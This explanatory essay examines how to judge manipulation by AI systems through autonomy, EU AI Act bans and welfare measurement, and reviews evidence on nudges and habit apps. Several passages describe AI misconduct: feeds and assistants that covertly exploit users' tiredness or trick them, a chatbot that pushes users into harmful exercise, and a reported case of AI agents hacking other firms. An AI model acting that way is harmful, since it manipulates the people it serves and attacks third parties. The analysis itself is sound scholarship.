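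*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. We could ask users whether they noticed, but they may misunderstand the software, and the question itself may prompt them to say yes. Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably has to be covert. On their view, someone who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. That seems wrong in the case of the nagging teenager, whose father knows exactly what she is doing and could still say no.

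The last axis, *harm*, requires comparing outcomes with some baseline and judging which changes are for the worse. The autonomy criterion works better if the definition of manipulation leaves harm out. If manipulation had to be harmful, an assistant that tricked its user into a sensible pension plan would not have manipulated her, and we could not state her complaint.

### Tricks that help and honest advice that hurts

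Manipulation can increase a person's autonomy in the long run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that opens up new careers and makes her better at questioning her own views. In another of its examples, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and someone manipulates her into sticking to her decision.

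Honest persuasion can also turn out badly. Suppose a chatbot gives a nurse an accurate account of what novelists earn, argues openly that she should write full-time, and leaves the decision to her. She thinks about it for a month and resigns. Five years later she is poor and miserable. The chatbot influenced her through her own judgment, but she is worse off than if she had stayed in her old job. A developer who ensures that a chatbot never manipulates anyone still has to check whether its advice is good.

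Influence is harder to judge when it offers true reasons at the wrong moment. In a case that Graff adapts from Noggle, a man decides after long thought to support a wildlife charity. An acquaintance who knows this then describes starving children to him in vivid detail. The hunger is real and is a good reason to give money, but Graff thinks there is something wrong with the acquaintance's behavior because it makes it harder for the man to keep to a considered decision. This seems too strict as a general rule, since people who never heard a moving argument after making up their minds could not discover that they had chosen badly. The complaint is more convincing against a feed, because a feed will use any mood that produces clicks, while the acquaintance can save his vivid descriptions for causes he thinks especially important.

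### A harm, a wrong or a warning sign

If governing one's own life is part of a good life, losing autonomy is itself a harm. We could then include autonomy in the harm formula's utility function, where a large gain in income could outweigh a small loss of autonomy. This approach works best for lasting damage. Someone who can no longer tell good reasons from bad, or no longer trusts herself to decide anything, lacks something valuable even when nobody is tricking her. The approach works less well for a single trick. The woman with the pension can still reason as well as before, so it is hard to say what she has lost.

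The trick still wronged her. According to the encyclopedia, few philosophers, if any, think that manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target. Philosophers disagree about whether autonomy explains why it is wrong. Sarah Buss argues that it mostly doesn't, because a manipulator usually relies on the target to make her own choice. She adds that an autonomous person wouldn't reject all manipulation, since falling in love involves a good deal of it. Those who think autonomy does explain the wrong can reply that people who make choices based on false information are less able to reach the goals they have set for themselves.

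Tonya's case is more awkward for them because the trick supports a decision she made autonomously, but it would still have been better to help her without a trick. Massimo Renzo argues that this is because even a well-meaning manipulator imposes a goal on someone instead of leaving her free to decide whether and how to pursue it. Sophie Gibert thinks manipulation is never wrong in itself, and that wrongful cases violate some other right, such as, perhaps, a right not to be lied to.

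Lost autonomy may also be a sign of likely harm. People use their judgment to protect themselves from bad deals, and those who try to get around it often do so because the other person would refuse if she thought about it. This is a good reason to be suspicious before we know the outcome. But the risk of harm can't fully explain why lost autonomy matters, because the woman can still object to being tricked even after we learn that the pension did well.

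It seems best to count damage to a person's ability to decide as a harm, and a trick that leaves this ability intact as a wrong, whether or not it also harms her. If so, measures of welfare could in principle detect the damage, but would miss tricks that wrong her without harming her.

### The EU's ban on manipulation

Two bans in the EU's AI Act combine an autonomy test with a requirement of harm. Both have applied since February 2025, and each has four conditions.

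| | Article 5(1)(a) | Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it | The same |
| Method | The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | The system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Distortion | The aim or effect is to materially distort people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they would not otherwise have made | The aim or effect is to materially distort the person's behavior |
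| Harm | This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to | The same |

*EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, explains that all four conditions must hold, with a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behavior and the harm. Violations can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are so high, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly.

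The ban can apply even if nobody intends the manipulation. The guidelines describe a well-being chatbot that is meant to keep users healthy but exploits their vulnerabilities and gets some of them to exercise without rest or water. The ban applies if users can reasonably be expected to follow this advice and suffer harm such as a heart attack, and the provider has not taken suitable precautions. It usually doesn't apply to a chatbot that occasionally makes up facts, if the provider has warned users and built in safeguards and the chatbot isn't meant for sensitive areas such as health.

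The ban doesn't cover lawful persuasion. The Commission describes this as presenting arguments or information in a way that appeals to reason and emotions, while explaining the system's objectives and how it works, giving accurate information and helping people evaluate it. So an appeal to emotion isn't manipulative in itself, but secretly inferring a customer's emotions to offer her higher prices when she is most likely to buy is. A language course that uses subliminal techniques isn't manipulative if it is open about them and learners freely agree.

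This description of persuasion sets a high standard, since few feeds explain their objectives to their users. But failing to meet it doesn't make a system illegal. According to the guidelines, as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the bans don't in principle cover applications that "are not reasonably likely to cause significant harms." The final wording of Article 5, like the Parliament's in 2023, therefore probably doesn't prohibit the pension trick. Other laws may still forbid it. EU consumer law prohibits misleading practices that could lead the average consumer to buy something she otherwise wouldn't.

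Small losses spread over many people also fail to meet the harm requirement. The Commission considers how many people are affected, but requires the effect on each individual to be significant. If a feed makes 100 million users each lose ten minutes of sleep a night, the total is almost 17 million hours, but perhaps none of them is significantly harmed.

Article 5(1)(a) also permits serious harm if people's ability to make an informed decision isn't impaired. An assistant that openly and accurately explains to an adult how to bet his savings doesn't violate it. Children have more protection, because Article 5(1)(b) doesn't require an impaired ability to decide. A game that uses unpredictable rewards to exploit children's weak self-control can be banned if it is likely to seriously harm them. Loneliness doesn't count as a vulnerability under Article 5(1)(b), since anyone can be lonely, but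 the Commission notes that exploiting it may violate Article 5(1)(a).

Authorities have been able to enforce the bans since August 2, 2025, but about six months later, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any action under them. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents hacked other firms, and that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers this. That case, also described in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), isn't about manipulation. The Act's rules for AI models may offer another way to address manipulation, since the Commission lists "harmful manipulation" among the systemic risks they cover (McNeil, 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*).

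An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, added two prohibitions that apply from December 2, 2026, bringing the total to ten, according to the website *EU AI Act prohibited practices*. The new prohibitions cover AI-generated child sexual abuse material and apps that digitally undress people, and neither concerns manipulation.

### How Maya's two changes came about

Maya installed the tutor because she wanted to learn the language. If it explains her mistakes, is honest about her progress and reminds her to practice at times she chose, then she practices 40 minutes an evening for good reasons and in line with her plans. The change therefore passes the autonomy test. It would be more doubtful if the tutor warned her every night that she was about to lose a 200-day streak and she practiced mainly to protect it. Even that might be acceptable if she had asked for the pressure, knowing that she would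 otherwise give up.

Judging the feed depends on facts that Maya doesn't have. Suppose she means to be asleep by eleven, and the feed has learned that gossip keeps her watching longest when she scrolls the way she does when tired. She knows that software chooses her videos, but not that it takes advantage of her tiredness. Klenk suggests comparing what a system shows with what it would have shown if it had aimed to reveal reasons. A feed with that aim might have shown Maya the time at eleven, since she meant to be asleep by then.

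If that is how the feed works, it fails the autonomy criterion, even if Maya now enjoys the gossip. If she has no other plans for her evenings and the feed just offers her things she likes, the objection is much weaker. To find out which is true, someone would need the company's records and permission to run tests on the feed. Either way, the feed probably violates neither EU ban, because ten minutes of lost sleep a night is unlikely to count as significant harm. It could still matter to Maya, depending on how it affects her health, mood and the rest of her life.

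## Measuring whether the person's life goes better

We could set aside how the feed influenced Maya and whether she approves, and find out whether it is bad for her by measuring how well she is doing. To do that, we need to know what to measure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, well-being (or welfare) is what is ultimately good for a person. Money isn't part of well-being, because it is good only for what it brings, but people disagree about what is part of it.

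### Three theories and four instruments

Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) traces this division to Derek Parfit.

- Hedonism: a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain.
- Desire theories: a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants.
- Objective list theories: some things, such as health, knowledge and friendship, are good for a person even if she neither wants nor enjoys them.

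Suppose a man's close friend online is really a chatbot, and he never finds out. A hedonist would say that he has lost nothing, since he enjoys the conversations as much as he would with a human. On a desire theory, he is worse off than he thinks, because he wanted a human friend and doesn't have one. On an objective list theory, if friendship is on the list and a chatbot can't provide it, he is missing something even if he never cared who was writing to him.

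Researchers have an instrument for each theory, though the matches are loose.

| Instrument | Procedure | Closest theory |
|---|---|---|
| Mood sampling | A phone app asks at various moments how the person feels | Hedonism |
| Life-satisfaction scale | She rates her life as a whole, often from 0 to 10 | Desire theories, applied to a whole life |
| Willingness to pay or accept | Researchers find the most she would pay to have something, or the least she would accept to give it up | Desire theories |
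| Outcomes | Researchers measure her health, skills or income | Objective list theories |

Mood sampling records a series of feelings but gives no way to weigh them against one another, as Bernheim points out in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016). Maya may be amused at eleven at night and tired at eight the next morning. Adding up her ratings treats one hour at 8 out of 10 as equal to two hours at 4, but she might not value them equally.

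When people judge an experience afterward, they give some moments more weight than others. In a 1993 experiment, Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had people hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the same people kept the hand in for an extra 30 seconds while the water warmed slightly, though it still hurt. The longer trial involved more pain, yet most people chose to repeat it, apparently because it ended less painfully. A feed that closed each session with a favorite video might likewise lead people to remember the evening as better than it was.

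A life-satisfaction scale lets a person decide how much each part of her life counts, but her weights can depend on what she is thinking about at the time. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) cites research on this "focusing illusion." Her answer can also depend on how the question is worded. Bernheim imagines a woman, Norma, whose parents told her she must feel very satisfied whenever she finished something difficult. She might say that turning down a glass of wine would give her more satisfaction than drinking it, and still think she would be better off drinking it.

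People also get used to things. In 1978, Philip Brickman and colleagues found that 22 lottery winners were not significantly happier than a comparison group. But a much larger Swedish study by Erik Lindqvist and colleagues in 2020 found that big prizes raised life satisfaction for over a decade, with a smaller effect on happiness. When someone's happiness or satisfaction ratings return to their starting point, either the feeling has faded or she has begun to use the scale differently, and we can't tell which from the ratings alone.

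Adaptation can also hide damage. In a 2003 experiment, Hans Van Dongen and colleagues limited people to four or six hours in bed a night for two weeks. The participants did steadily worse on tests of attention, but after the first few days they hardly felt any sleepier.

Researchers who rely on tests of attention, blood pressure or language skill avoid this problem, but they can't tell from the results whether the person cares about the outcome or what she gave up for it. For example, a step counter records the same 5,000 steps for a walk she enjoyed with a friend as for one she hated in the rain.

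### Treating choices as evidence

Economists mostly judge welfare by what people choose. This saves them from picking a theory of what makes a life go well, because each person can weigh pleasure, health and friends in her own way. They often express welfare in money, but a rich person will pay more than a poor one for the same benefit.

A more basic difficulty is that people's choices conflict. In a 1990 experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, and their median valuation of the mug was $3.12. Others received the mug first and then said what prices they would sell it back for, and their median was $7.12. Both groups had the same options, a mug or some money to take home. It seems irrational to value a mug more than twice as much because it is already yours, but we can't tell from that which price is wrong.

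Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a rule for such cases. Option *x* is better for a person than option *y*, written *x* P\* *y*, if and only if

*y* ∉ *C*(*X*, *d*) for every (*X*, *d*) in *G* such that *X* contains both *x* and *y*.

- *X* is the set of options she can choose from.
- *d* is an ancillary condition, a circumstance that may affect her choice but that we don't treat as part of what she gets, such as the time of day or the order of a menu.
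- *C*(*X*, *d*) is the set of options she is willing to choose in those circumstances.
- *G* is the set of choice situations that we accept as evidence of her welfare.

So *x* is better for her than *y* if she never chooses *y* when she could have *x*. If her choices conflict, the rule leaves the two unranked. Suppose she would sell an object for various amounts between $3 and $5, depending on the circumstances. Bernheim concludes only that it is worth between $3 and $5 to her. Bernheim and Rangel prove that, under weak assumptions, their rule never ranks options in a circle, and that every other rule that never overrules a choice ranks fewer of them.

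This caution means the rule often can't rank the options when we most want it to. In the morning, Maya would choose to block her feed after eleven at night, but at eleven she opens it. The rule ranks neither option as better for her, because she sometimes chooses each. We might ask her which choice to trust, but she would have to answer before eleven, and whether to trust a choice made away from temptation is what is in dispute. Bernheim and Rangel therefore doubt that choices about choices can settle such conflicts.

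They would instead remove from *G* any choice a person makes while misunderstanding her options. American visitors to Britain sometimes step in front of cars because they look only to the left, but nobody infers that they wanted to be hit. In Bernheim's example, Norma picks a yellow box because she remembers seeing bananas in it, but it contains pears. She is wrong about what is in the box, not about which fruit she likes. Bernheim argues that behavioral economists have found many cases where people misunderstand their options, but have never shown that people like something too much.

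If Maya opens the feed expecting to watch for five minutes and watches for forty, we can ignore that choice and rely on the one she made in the morning. If she knows how long she will watch and opens it anyway, we have to count both. This rule seems sensible, but a persuasive enough system could get people to choose almost anything in some circumstances, and the more their choices conflict, the fewer options we can rank. Bernheim and Rangel mention removing situations that "confuse or manipulate the decision maker," but we would then need to define manipulation before we could measure welfare.

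### A voluntary choice that loses a dollar

An internality is a harm or benefit to a person from her own choice that she doesn't take into account when choosing. Economists who use the idea estimate the difference between the value people act on and the value they actually get.

Suppose Leo acts as if an hour on a video app were worth $3 to him, but its true value to him is $1. The hour also costs him $2, which is what he would have gained by spending it on something else. Leaving money prices aside:

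- Net value he acts on: $3 − $2 = $1, so he opens the app.
- Net value he gets: $1 − $2 = −$1.

The internality is the $2 by which Leo overvalues the hour. He has lost $1, even though nobody forced or deceived him. An economist who assumed he had valued the hour correctly would instead record a $1 gain. Over 100 such hours, the economist would record a $100 gain when Leo had lost $100.

A fee of $2 an hour would stop Leo, because he would then expect to lose a dollar. But suppose another user, Ana, also acts as if the hour were worth $3, and she is right. The fee stops her too, and she loses the dollar an hour she was gaining. If half the users are like Leo and half are like Ana, the fee does no good overall. This is one reason to take seriously an objection that Brian Mannix and Susan Dudley raised in a debate with Hunt Allcott and Cass Sunstein in the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Point/Counterpoint*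 (2015). By the Center's summary, they object that the case for regulating internalities rests on a model that implausibly assumes all consumers have the same bias.

In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) used an experiment with about 2,000 American adults to estimate the internality for social media. Under simplifying assumptions, they put the loss from self-control problems at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20.3 billion a year for all American users. They also cite estimates that a single platform brings its American users between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay. These figures are compatible, since people can use something too much and still be better off with it than without it.

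Paying the same participants to use less social media also raised an overall index of well-being, based on their survey answers, by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because they could concentrate better. Happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety didn't change significantly. The participants had cut down for six weeks at most, so these results don't rule out larger effects over a longer time.

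The $4.62 estimate assumes that people are better off doing what they planned in advance. Bernheim objects to this as a general rule, because one could equally hold that people overthink their plans and live best in the moment. He suspects economists who favor the long view of being "successful workaholics believing that everyone else ought to be more like them." The objection is weaker when a feed keeps people up before a workday, but it shows that the figure depends on a judgment about how to live as well as a measurement.

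### Whether there is a true value to find

Infante and colleagues have a deeper objection, which Robert Sugden has since developed in a book. Many behavioral economists try to work out what someone would prefer if she made no errors, and treat the result as her true preference. Infante and colleagues say this assumes, without evidence, that every person contains a perfectly rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped in a shell of faulty psychology.

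They give the example of Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit is more prominent on a cafeteria counter. They then imagine a copy of Joe with Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. This copy knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may not settle which is better for him overall. In that case, he can choose the more prominent one, as Joe does, without making a mistake, and correcting every error in Joe's reasoning would not give us a true preference between cake and fruit. Similarly, an hour on the app might be worth $3 to Leo in one mood and $1 in another, with no fact about which is correct.

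The objection doesn't apply everywhere. Infante and colleagues accept that someone who pays more than necessary for identical electricity has made a mistake.

Daniel Hausman replies that we can sometimes identify what a person would rationally prefer without assuming any inner agent. His example is a woman who cares about her health, knows that sugar binges are bad for it, and regrets each one as soon as it is over. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden are not persuaded in *'On the Econ within'* (2016). Hausman seems right about this woman, because her regret, her knowledge and her general concern for her health all count against the binges. But his reply won't help with someone who has mixed feelings about her feed and never regrets an evening on it for long.

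Bernheim agrees that true preferences are probably a fiction. At any moment he may be worried about money, pleased by a good wine and irritated by a mosquito bite, and he doubts that these add up to an overall feeling until someone asks him for one. He therefore defends the choice rule by arguing that when people choose, they weigh everything to pick what is best for them, which is also what a policymaker acting on their behalf is trying to do. Thoma (2021) also argues that Bernheim and Rangel's framework can survive Sugden's criticism if we rethink why economists defer to people's choices.

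In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden argues that people's opportunities take priority over their welfare, and over particular parts of it such as health, so he would rather ask what people are able to do than how well their lives go. This respects people who don't want anyone to measure how well they live. But a feed gives Maya another way to spend her evening and takes no option away, so it is hard to see how we could criticize it on this basis, even if it made her ill.

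### When the product has changed the price

Even if people have true preferences, a product may change them. When Maya installed the feed, she would have paid $2 a month for it, and a year later she would pay $12. She may have learned to enjoy it more, as people learn to enjoy opera, and then the extra $10 reflects a real gain. Or she may have become restless whenever she can't scroll, and would be paying mainly to relieve a discomfort the feed caused. She would pay $12 in either case, so a company could raise the measured value of its product just by making people more uncomfortable without it.

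Asking how much she would accept to give up the feed doesn't solve this, since she would want compensation for the restlessness too. Asking her again after a long break would be better. Allcott and colleagues paid people to cut down on social media and found that they were still using it less six weeks after the payments ended, so how much people want it depends partly on how much they have been using it.

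The internality calculation has the same problem. We can use it to show that Leo misjudges what an hour is worth to him, but only if the hour's true value stays at $1. If the app has changed what he wants, the hour has one true value for Leo as he was and another for Leo as he is now, and we again have to ask which self should decide.

### A direction that doesn't depend on approval

Measures of mood and health are less exposed to this problem, because we can take someone's blood pressure without knowing what she wants. Alice's assistant made her content with an unhealthy diet, but her blood tests could still show the diet's effects. If an assistant persuades a compulsive gambler to stop, we can tell from his savings, sleep and mood whether he changed for the better, which we couldn't tell from a measure of how far he changed.

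We still need a theory of welfare to interpret the results. If Bob is happier as a conspiracy theorist, a hedonist has to count his conversion as a benefit to him. On an objective-list theory that includes knowledge, he has lost something important. On a desire theory, we again face the problem that Bob wanted different things before and after his conversion.

A gain in welfare also looks the same however it came about, so none of the four instruments would detect the pension trick.

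Welfare scores are also risky as training objectives. A feed rewarded for users' life-satisfaction ratings could raise those ratings without improving anyone's life, as Alice's assistant did with her satisfaction. Health outcomes are harder to fake, but a system that pursued only one of them would neglect other parts of a person's life, just as a fitness coach might improve a client's heart health while damaging her social life.

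Someone also has to choose the theory, the instrument and the weights. If that isn't the person whose life is being measured, using the criterion risks paternalism, overriding people's choices for their own good. Mannix and Dudley warn against giving regulators that kind of control. Bernheim would add that if Norma knows what apples and pears are like and prefers apples, an economist who disagrees has no objective basis for correcting her.

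Sunstein and Richard Thaler reply that some influence is unavoidable, because a cafeteria has to put something at the front of the counter. A feed also has to put something first, but that doesn't show that whoever arranges it knows what is good for its users. In *Brave New World?* (2024), Sunstein proposes AI "choice engines" that would help people overcome biases and poor information while leaving them free to choose. Such an engine could safely recommend a cheaper supplier of the same electricity, but a recommendation to scroll less would depend on a judgment about which of the user's conflicting valuations is right.

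Infante and colleagues answer part of the worry by pointing out that we can investigate whether someone is worse off without assuming that a government should do anything about it. A friend might see that Maya would be better off without the feed and still think the decision is hers. A developer can't separate judging from intervening so easily, because training a system on a welfare score applies one view of the good life to everyone who uses it.

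### What the instruments would show about Maya

Suppose we measured Maya's life after a year and estimated what each result would have been without the feed or without the tutor. These figures are invented.

| | Feed | Tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Mood during the extra 40 minutes (0 to 10) | 6 instead of 5 | 4 instead of 5 |
| Life satisfaction (0 to 10) | 7, no change | 7.5 instead of 7 |
| Willingness to pay, per month | $12 | $12 |
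| Outcome | 10 minutes less sleep a night | Can read a simple novel in the language |

Judging by her mood, the feed helps her and the tutor harms her. The tutor does better than the feed on her life satisfaction and the outcomes, and she is willing to pay the same amount for each.

Part of this disagreement comes from measuring her mood for too short a time. The feed raises it by 1 point for 40 minutes, a gain of 40 point-minutes a day. If the lost sleep lowers her mood by 0.1 points over the 16 hours (960 minutes) she is awake, she loses 96 point-minutes. The feed would then make her less happy overall, even though she enjoys the videos. Nobody could detect a drop of 0.1 in one person's ratings, so we would have to estimate it from a large trial. The tutor might also look better over a longer period, if she later enjoys talking to people in the language.

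Better measurement might not remove disagreement about whether a person's life has gone better. A strict hedonist would have to say that the tutor made Maya's life slightly worse because her evenings were dull. That seems wrong, since she wanted to learn the language and did, and most people would count being able to read in another language as good for her.

The feed is harder to judge. If the lost sleep does lower her mood all day, the feed is bad for her by a hedonist's standard and bad for her health. The $12 she would pay for it is weak evidence against that, because the feed may have created the need she is paying to satisfy. If she feels no worse the next day, the only evidence against the feed is ten minutes of lost sleep, and a person who knowingly gives that up for 40 minutes of fun isn't making an obvious mistake.

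## Nudges and habit apps

Suppose Maya decides she would rather have her ten minutes of sleep. Her phone's manufacturer could ship the phone with a setting that closes the feed at eleven and lets her reopen it with a tap, or she could install an app and tell it to do the same thing. The manufacturer's setting is a nudge. The app is a habit app, which is software people install to make themselves do more or less of something. Both would look the same on her screen, but somebody else chose the nudge's goal, while Maya chose the app's goal herself.

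A default determines what happens to people who do nothing. If a country registers everyone as an organ donor unless they opt out, many people stay registered because opting out takes effort, and others because they read the default as a recommendation. A reminder from the dentist helps people who would have forgotten their appointment. Dung (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications*, places nudges between informing and coercing. For example, moving the salad to eye level may lead more people to take it without teaching them that salad is healthy or forcing them to eat it.

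Habit apps use the same techniques and a few others. A streak counts how many days in a row someone has done what she set out to do. A commitment device penalizes a later lapse or makes it impossible, for example by holding a deposit that the user loses if she smokes. Some apps also learn when and how to prompt each user by trying different messages at different times and sending more of whatever gets a response.

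### How much nudges change behavior

Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, combined 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. On an IQ scale, a difference of that size is about six and a half points. They also found moderate publication bias, meaning studies with positive results were more likely to be published.

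Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (*No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, 2022) reanalyzed the same data and judged the bias severe. They combined two kinds of statistical model. One estimates how likely researchers are to publish each kind of result, and the other tests whether small, imprecise studies report suspiciously large effects. After this correction, the average effect fell to 0.04, or to 0.11 when they kept only the most precise estimate from each study. The corrected average was zero for nudges that provide information. It was 0.12 for nudges that change the structure of a choice, which include defaults, with a plausible range of 0 to 0.43.

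*What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), a post on the psychology blog Replication Index, disputes how people have read this result. The correction assumes that the true effects of different nudges form a symmetrical bell curve. Because 91% of the published effects are positive and most are small, a bell curve that fits them is centered near zero, which implies that many studies with negative effects went unpublished. But the same data would arise if most nudges did very little, a few did a lot, and hardly any backfired. Even in the model that Maier and colleagues used, the nudges that work in the intended direction have an average effect of 0.26.

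Some of the effects in the average are also hard to interpret. The largest, at 3.08 standard deviations, comes from a cafeteria that served bigger portions on some days. Many customers cleared their plates, so the amounts they ate hardly varied, and dividing by that small variation made the effect very large. Measured by the calories in the whole meal, it was about 0.8. The blog Data Colada uses the same nudging studies to criticize meta-analysis in general, because an average over such different interventions describes none of them.

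One way to avoid publication bias is to use records from researchers who kept every result. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) compares the records of two American "nudge units," teams that test nudges for government agencies, with trials in academic journals. It excludes changes to default options from both samples.

| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
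| Participants | 505,337 | over 23 million |
| Typical number of people who received a nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Did the desired thing without a nudge | 26.0% | 17.2% |
| Average increase, in percentage points | 8.7 | 1.4 |

In the nudge units' trials, nudges led about one person in 70 (1.4 percentage points) to do something they would not otherwise have done. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that an academic trial with no significant result has only a 10% chance of being written up and published. Correcting for this lowers the academic average to 3.2 points. The remaining gap may be due to differences in the nudges themselves, since academics more often approached people in person while the units mostly sent letters and emails. The units' trials are good evidence that ordinary government nudges work a little, but they provide little evidence about defaults, which agencies could rarely change.

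Later reviews have found the same pattern on a larger scale. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (Conti, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) discusses a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses covering 1,638 studies. Its average effect of 0.27 holds up under one method of correcting for publication bias but falls to almost exactly zero under another, which may overcorrect. *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) reached the conclusion in its title after correcting for publication bias.

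A small effect can still be worth having if the alternatives are expensive or unpopular. In *The Value of Behavioral Policies*, List, Rodemeier and colleagues (2026) used more than 1,200 estimates from over 600 studies to calculate the price change that would have the same effect as the average nudge. Energy nudges cut household electricity use by 4.75%, and a 1% price rise cuts it by 0.45%, so matching the nudges would take a tax of about 11%, which few politicians would want to propose. The average nudge toward a flu shot increases vaccination as much as making the shot free. If publication bias has inflated the 4.75% estimate, the equivalent tax is proportionally smaller.

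### What households would pay for a letter

These figures don't measure whether the people who changed their behavior are better off. For example, a trial that records only gas use will capture the money someone saves by turning down the heating, but not that they are sitting in a colder room.

Allcott and Kessler (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, tried to measure both for home energy reports, letters that compare a household's energy use with its neighbors' and suggest ways to save. According to J-PAL's *The Welfare Effects of Behavioral Energy Conservation in the United States*, the experiment covered 19,929 households in New York State that heated with gas. About half, chosen at random, received up to four letters over the winter of 2014–15. The last letter came with a survey that offered choices involving real money. For example, a household might have to choose between a $10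 check and a $9 check plus four more letters. A household that chose the letters valued them at $1 or more. Other choices let households show that they would give up money to stop the letters.

On average, households would pay about $2.80 for a second winter of letters, but 34% would rather not have them even for free. The gain to society, counting the cost of the program and the benefit of lower emissions, was $0.77 per household. That is after subtracting about $2.10 in costs to households that don't appear on a gas bill, such as time, discomfort and guilt. An ordinary evaluation would have left those costs out and reported a gain of roughly $2.87, almost four times the true gain.

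Allcott and Kessler asked each household how much it valued the letters and found that a third would have preferred not to receive them. The average effect on gas use would not have shown this. The households had already received the letters for a winter, so they knew what they were accepting or refusing. Their answers are still choices, though, and people can misjudge what is good for them.

The guilt matters because it can change behavior without correcting any mistake. In Allcott and Kessler's model, a household uses energy up to the point where

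*v* = *p* + *μ*,

where *v* is the value of one more unit of energy to the household, *p* is its price and *μ* is how bad the household feels about using it. Raising *μ* by two cents has the same effect on the meter as a two-cent tax. But the government can spend the revenue from a tax or hand it back, and nobody receives anything when people feel guilty. When the survey reminded households that the letters compared them with their neighbors, they would pay $0.69 less. Heavy users were more likely to say that the letters made them feel pressured or guilty.

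List and colleagues' main welfare estimates assume that nudges work by reducing mistakes, so the estimates are too high if nudges also make people feel guilty. They tested other assumptions and got different amounts but the same ranking of policies. Nudges do well per dollar of public money, but the best possible energy tax would produce about seven times the total gain of the best possible energy nudge, because nudges can't change behavior enough.

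Allcott and Kessler also trained a simple algorithm to predict which households would gain most from the letters. Sending letters only to those households would have roughly doubled the total gain. This is personalization aimed at welfare. A company that sent letters to the households likely to cut back most could end up with a different list, including more people who cut back because they felt ashamed.

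### The same average, a different result

A nudge can also move people in the right direction on average and still do harm. *When Do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?* (Allcott, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses the hypothetical example of a health warning on sugary drinks. Some shoppers pay too little attention to their health and drink too much. Others already consider their health carefully and drink the right amount for them. The inattentive shoppers may not notice the warning either, while the careful ones give up a drink they were right to enjoy.

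Suppose a drink costs $2. Carla is careful and knows the drink is worth $2.50 to her. Ivan is inattentive and acts as if it were worth $2.60 to him, but it is worth only $1.50. Both buy it, so Carla gains 50 cents and Ivan loses 50 cents.

| The label lowers what they would pay by | Who stops buying | Change in their total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 for Carla, $0.20 for Ivan | Carla | −$0.50 |
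| $0.20 for Carla, $1.00 for Ivan | Ivan | +$0.50 |

Sales of sugary drinks fall by half in both rows, so an evaluator who only counts drinks sold can't tell which row describes the real world. The evaluator would also have to measure how mistaken each shopper was to begin with.

Allcott and colleagues did this in two online experiments, one with drinks that some participants really received and one with hypothetical car leases. All the drink labels reduced demand for sugary drinks, and all the car labels reduced demand for cars that use more fuel. But the drink labels had more effect on less biased people, and the effects of the car labels had no detectable relation to how mistaken people were. The researchers' best estimate is that, with no tax in place, the drink labels were slightly beneficial overall and the car labels slightly harmful. A graphic warning reduced demand for sugary drinks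 more than an enlarged nutrition label did, but its overall effect was worse. The researchers don't expect these exact figures to hold in shops, and their measure of bias for drinks relies on strong assumptions about nutrition knowledge and self-control. Even so, the experiments give good reason to distrust a nudge when the only evidence for it is that it changed behavior.

### Goals that people set themselves

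Nudges seem to work better for one-time choices than for things people have to keep doing. In the synthesis that Conti and colleagues discuss, the average effect was 0.45 for environmental behavior, 0.33 for food and only 0.17 for health, where it could well be zero. They point out that many health goals, such as exercising or taking medicine, require effort every time. The differences between these areas weren't statistically reliable, so this is only a plausible explanation. It does fit the way defaults work, since employees can join a pension plan by doing nothing but have to make an effort each time they exercise.

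Habit apps are for this second kind of goal, and some of the best evidence on them comes from Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's social media experiment. They gave a random group a feature for setting daily time limits on their own apps, which took effect the next day. Participants weren't paid to use the feature, but over 12 weeks it cut their use of social media and similar apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Someone with perfect self-control would have no reason to limit her own future use, so they took this as evidence of self-control problems, to which they attribute 31% of social media use.

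*Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec* (Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen, 2023) reports a six-week study of 280 users. When a user taps an app she has chosen to restrict, one sec makes her wait a few seconds and then asks whether she still wants to open it. Users turned back 36% of the time, and by the end they were trying to open the restricted apps 37% less often than in the first week. Riedel develops the app. The study had no comparison group, and people probably install such an app when they are most annoyed with their phones, so some of the decline might have happened anyway.

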